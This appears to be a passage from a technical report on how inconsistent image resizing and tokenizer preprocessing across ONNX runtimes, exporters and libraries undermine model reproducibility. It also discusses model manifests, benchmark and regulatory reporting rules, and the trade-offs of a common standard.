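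Some programs that run ONNX models support only part of the Resize operator. According to its operator table, TensorRT 10.15, NVIDIA's software for running models on its processors, supports neither cubic mode nor antialiasing for Resize. Unity's *Supported ONNX operators* lists four unsupported Resize parameters, including the cubic constant and exclude_outside. It does not specify whether a model that uses them fails to load or silently runs without them.

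ONNX Runtime's *CoreML Execution Provider* covers running models through Apple's Core ML. For Apple's older model format, it lists the accepted Resize settings, which include only one of the six grids. For the newer format, it refers readers to the source code because there are "too many permutations" to describe.

Other programs accept a setting but carry it out wrongly. *Fix round_prefer_ceil nearest mode for negative halfway values in Resize op* reports that one rounding rule in ONNX Runtime turned −0.5 into −1, although the specification required 0. ONNX Runtime's *[webgpu/js] Optimize resize webgpu op & fix precision issues* reports that in the browser version, 21,600 divided by 72 apparently came out as 299.999 instead of 300. Rounding down then selected position 299. Aidge's developers kept a list of tests they expected to fail, and Eclipse Aidge's *[onnx] Fix resize's output missmatch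 for forward tests* records that some of Aidge's outputs differed from ONNX's.

A saved model file can also contain the wrong setting. PyTorch's bicubic resize uses a = −0.5 with antialiasing, to match Pillow, and −0.75 without it, to match OpenCV. PyTorch's newer ONNX exporter wrote −0.75 in both cases, so a program that followed the file exactly gave the wrong result for antialiased resizes.

GitHub's *Fix bicubic antialias export* (2026) includes a test on random pixels with values between 0 and 1. The average error was 0.00531, or about 1.4 brightness steps out of 255. Correcting the constant reduced the error by a factor of 32. Photographs have less fine detail than random pixels, so their errors would probably be smaller.

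The exporter's tests compared only output shapes, so they could not detect this error. But the cause was easy to confirm because a user could read the constant in the file, change it and run the model again.

### Model manifests and today's repositories

*Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model* (Dakkak, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) proposed describing a model's whole preprocessing in one file, called a model manifest. In the example for Inception-v3, the software decodes the image as red, green and blue, keeps the central 87.5%, resizes it to 299 by 299 pixels with a bilinear filter, subtracts 127.5 and divides by 127.5. The software carries out the steps in the order listed in the file.

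The manifest also names a container, a package that holds a particular version of TensorFlow and the libraries it needs. With this system, the researchers came within 0.04 percentage points of the reported top-1 accuracy for five of six classifiers; the sixth, Inception-v3, scored 0.36 points lower. Colleagues who added their own models usually needed less than ten minutes to write a manifest.

The container probably accounts for much of the success, because the written settings leave gaps. The example has no entry for antialiasing, the sampling grid or the decoding library. It also specifies both a square output and the original proportions. A 600 by 400 photograph measures 525 by 350 after the crop, so the software cannot meet both requirements without cropping again or adding padding.

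On Hugging Face's site, an image model usually comes with a file called preprocessor_config.json, which gives the target size, the resizing filter and the normalization values. The file normally leaves the order of the steps to the code that reads it, and it does not name a JPEG decoder. Hugging Face's Transformers library has had two versions of this code for many models, one based on Pillow and a faster one based on torchvision. The library has displayed a warning that switching to the faster version causes minor differences in outputs.

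Tokenizer files are more complete than image-preprocessing files because their contents usually determine nearly the whole result. But the software supplies the character tables, and a library can ignore a correct file, as Transformers did with some models derived from Llama 3.

### What reporting rules require

Few general rules require developers to state their preprocessing in enough detail to reproduce it. MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark of how fast hardware and software run models, comes close to such a rule. Entrants in its closed division, which is for direct comparisons, must use preprocessing equivalent to that of a reference implementation.

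Equivalent preprocessing can still differ from the reference, and the benchmark's accuracy check allows a small loss. For ResNet-50, the target was 99% of the reference accuracy of 76.46%, so an entry could lose 0.76 points and still pass. In *SysNoise*, changing the resizer lowered a ResNet-50 model's accuracy by an average of 0.75 points, so the accuracy check alone could miss a typical resizing difference.

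Research conferences rely mostly on checklists to request code and system requirements from authors. Dakkak and colleagues object that authors will ignore a demanding checklist, while a loose one leads to descriptions of uneven quality. In its guidance, the network of government evaluators asks for logs of a model's inputs, but not specifically for token IDs.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation and, where appropriate, to give users specifications for the input data. A regulator could read these requirements as covering preprocessing, but the Act does not mention resizing methods or tokenizers. A provider could specify "color images of at least 299 by 299 pixels" and leave out all the preprocessing details that caused the differences between libraries.

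### The costs of a common standard

Enforcing exact agreement can make software slower. ONNX Runtime can run models in a browser through WebNN, an interface to the computer's hardware. It used to check the sampling grid of each resize and send unsupported cases to the main processor. ONNX Runtime's *[WebNN] Remove validation for coordinate_transformation_mode* explains that the developers removed the check because this slowed down an image generator. They argued that the supported and unsupported grids give identical results for nearest-pixel resizing by whole-number factors.

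That is correct for these enlargements, because both grids repeat each pixel when an image doubles in size. With linear interpolation, however, one grid turned the example row white and the other turned it black. If the removed check also covered such cases, the faster software could now return different images without a warning.

Researchers can save some time by using the exact program only when they need it. *TensorBLEU* offers a faster way to compute BLEU during training, with sacreBLEU still used for published scores.

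Hardware is a harder constraint, because a software update cannot change a circuit. NVIDIA's documentation for its deep-learning accelerator, a fixed part of some chips, lists only certain combinations of grid and rounding rule for nearest-pixel resizing. A camera's built-in JPEG decoder may offer no options. For such devices, a standard could set a tolerance, as the radiomics teams did, and the developer could train the model on images from the device's decoder.

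A standard can also preserve a poor default. ONNX's default resize picks the nearest pixel without antialiasing, which works badly for shrinking photographs. Changing that default for existing files would silently alter every model that relies on it. ONNX avoids this by versioning each operator, so old files can keep the old default while new files get a better one. The version number in sacreBLEU's signature serves a similar purpose.

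If every system used the same resizer, an attacker could prepare one image that worked on many of them. But today's variety of resizers gives a particular target little protection, so the choice of resizer matters more than how many systems share it. A shared nearest-pixel filter would expose every system to the original image-scaling attack, whereas an antialiasing filter would make that attack visible.
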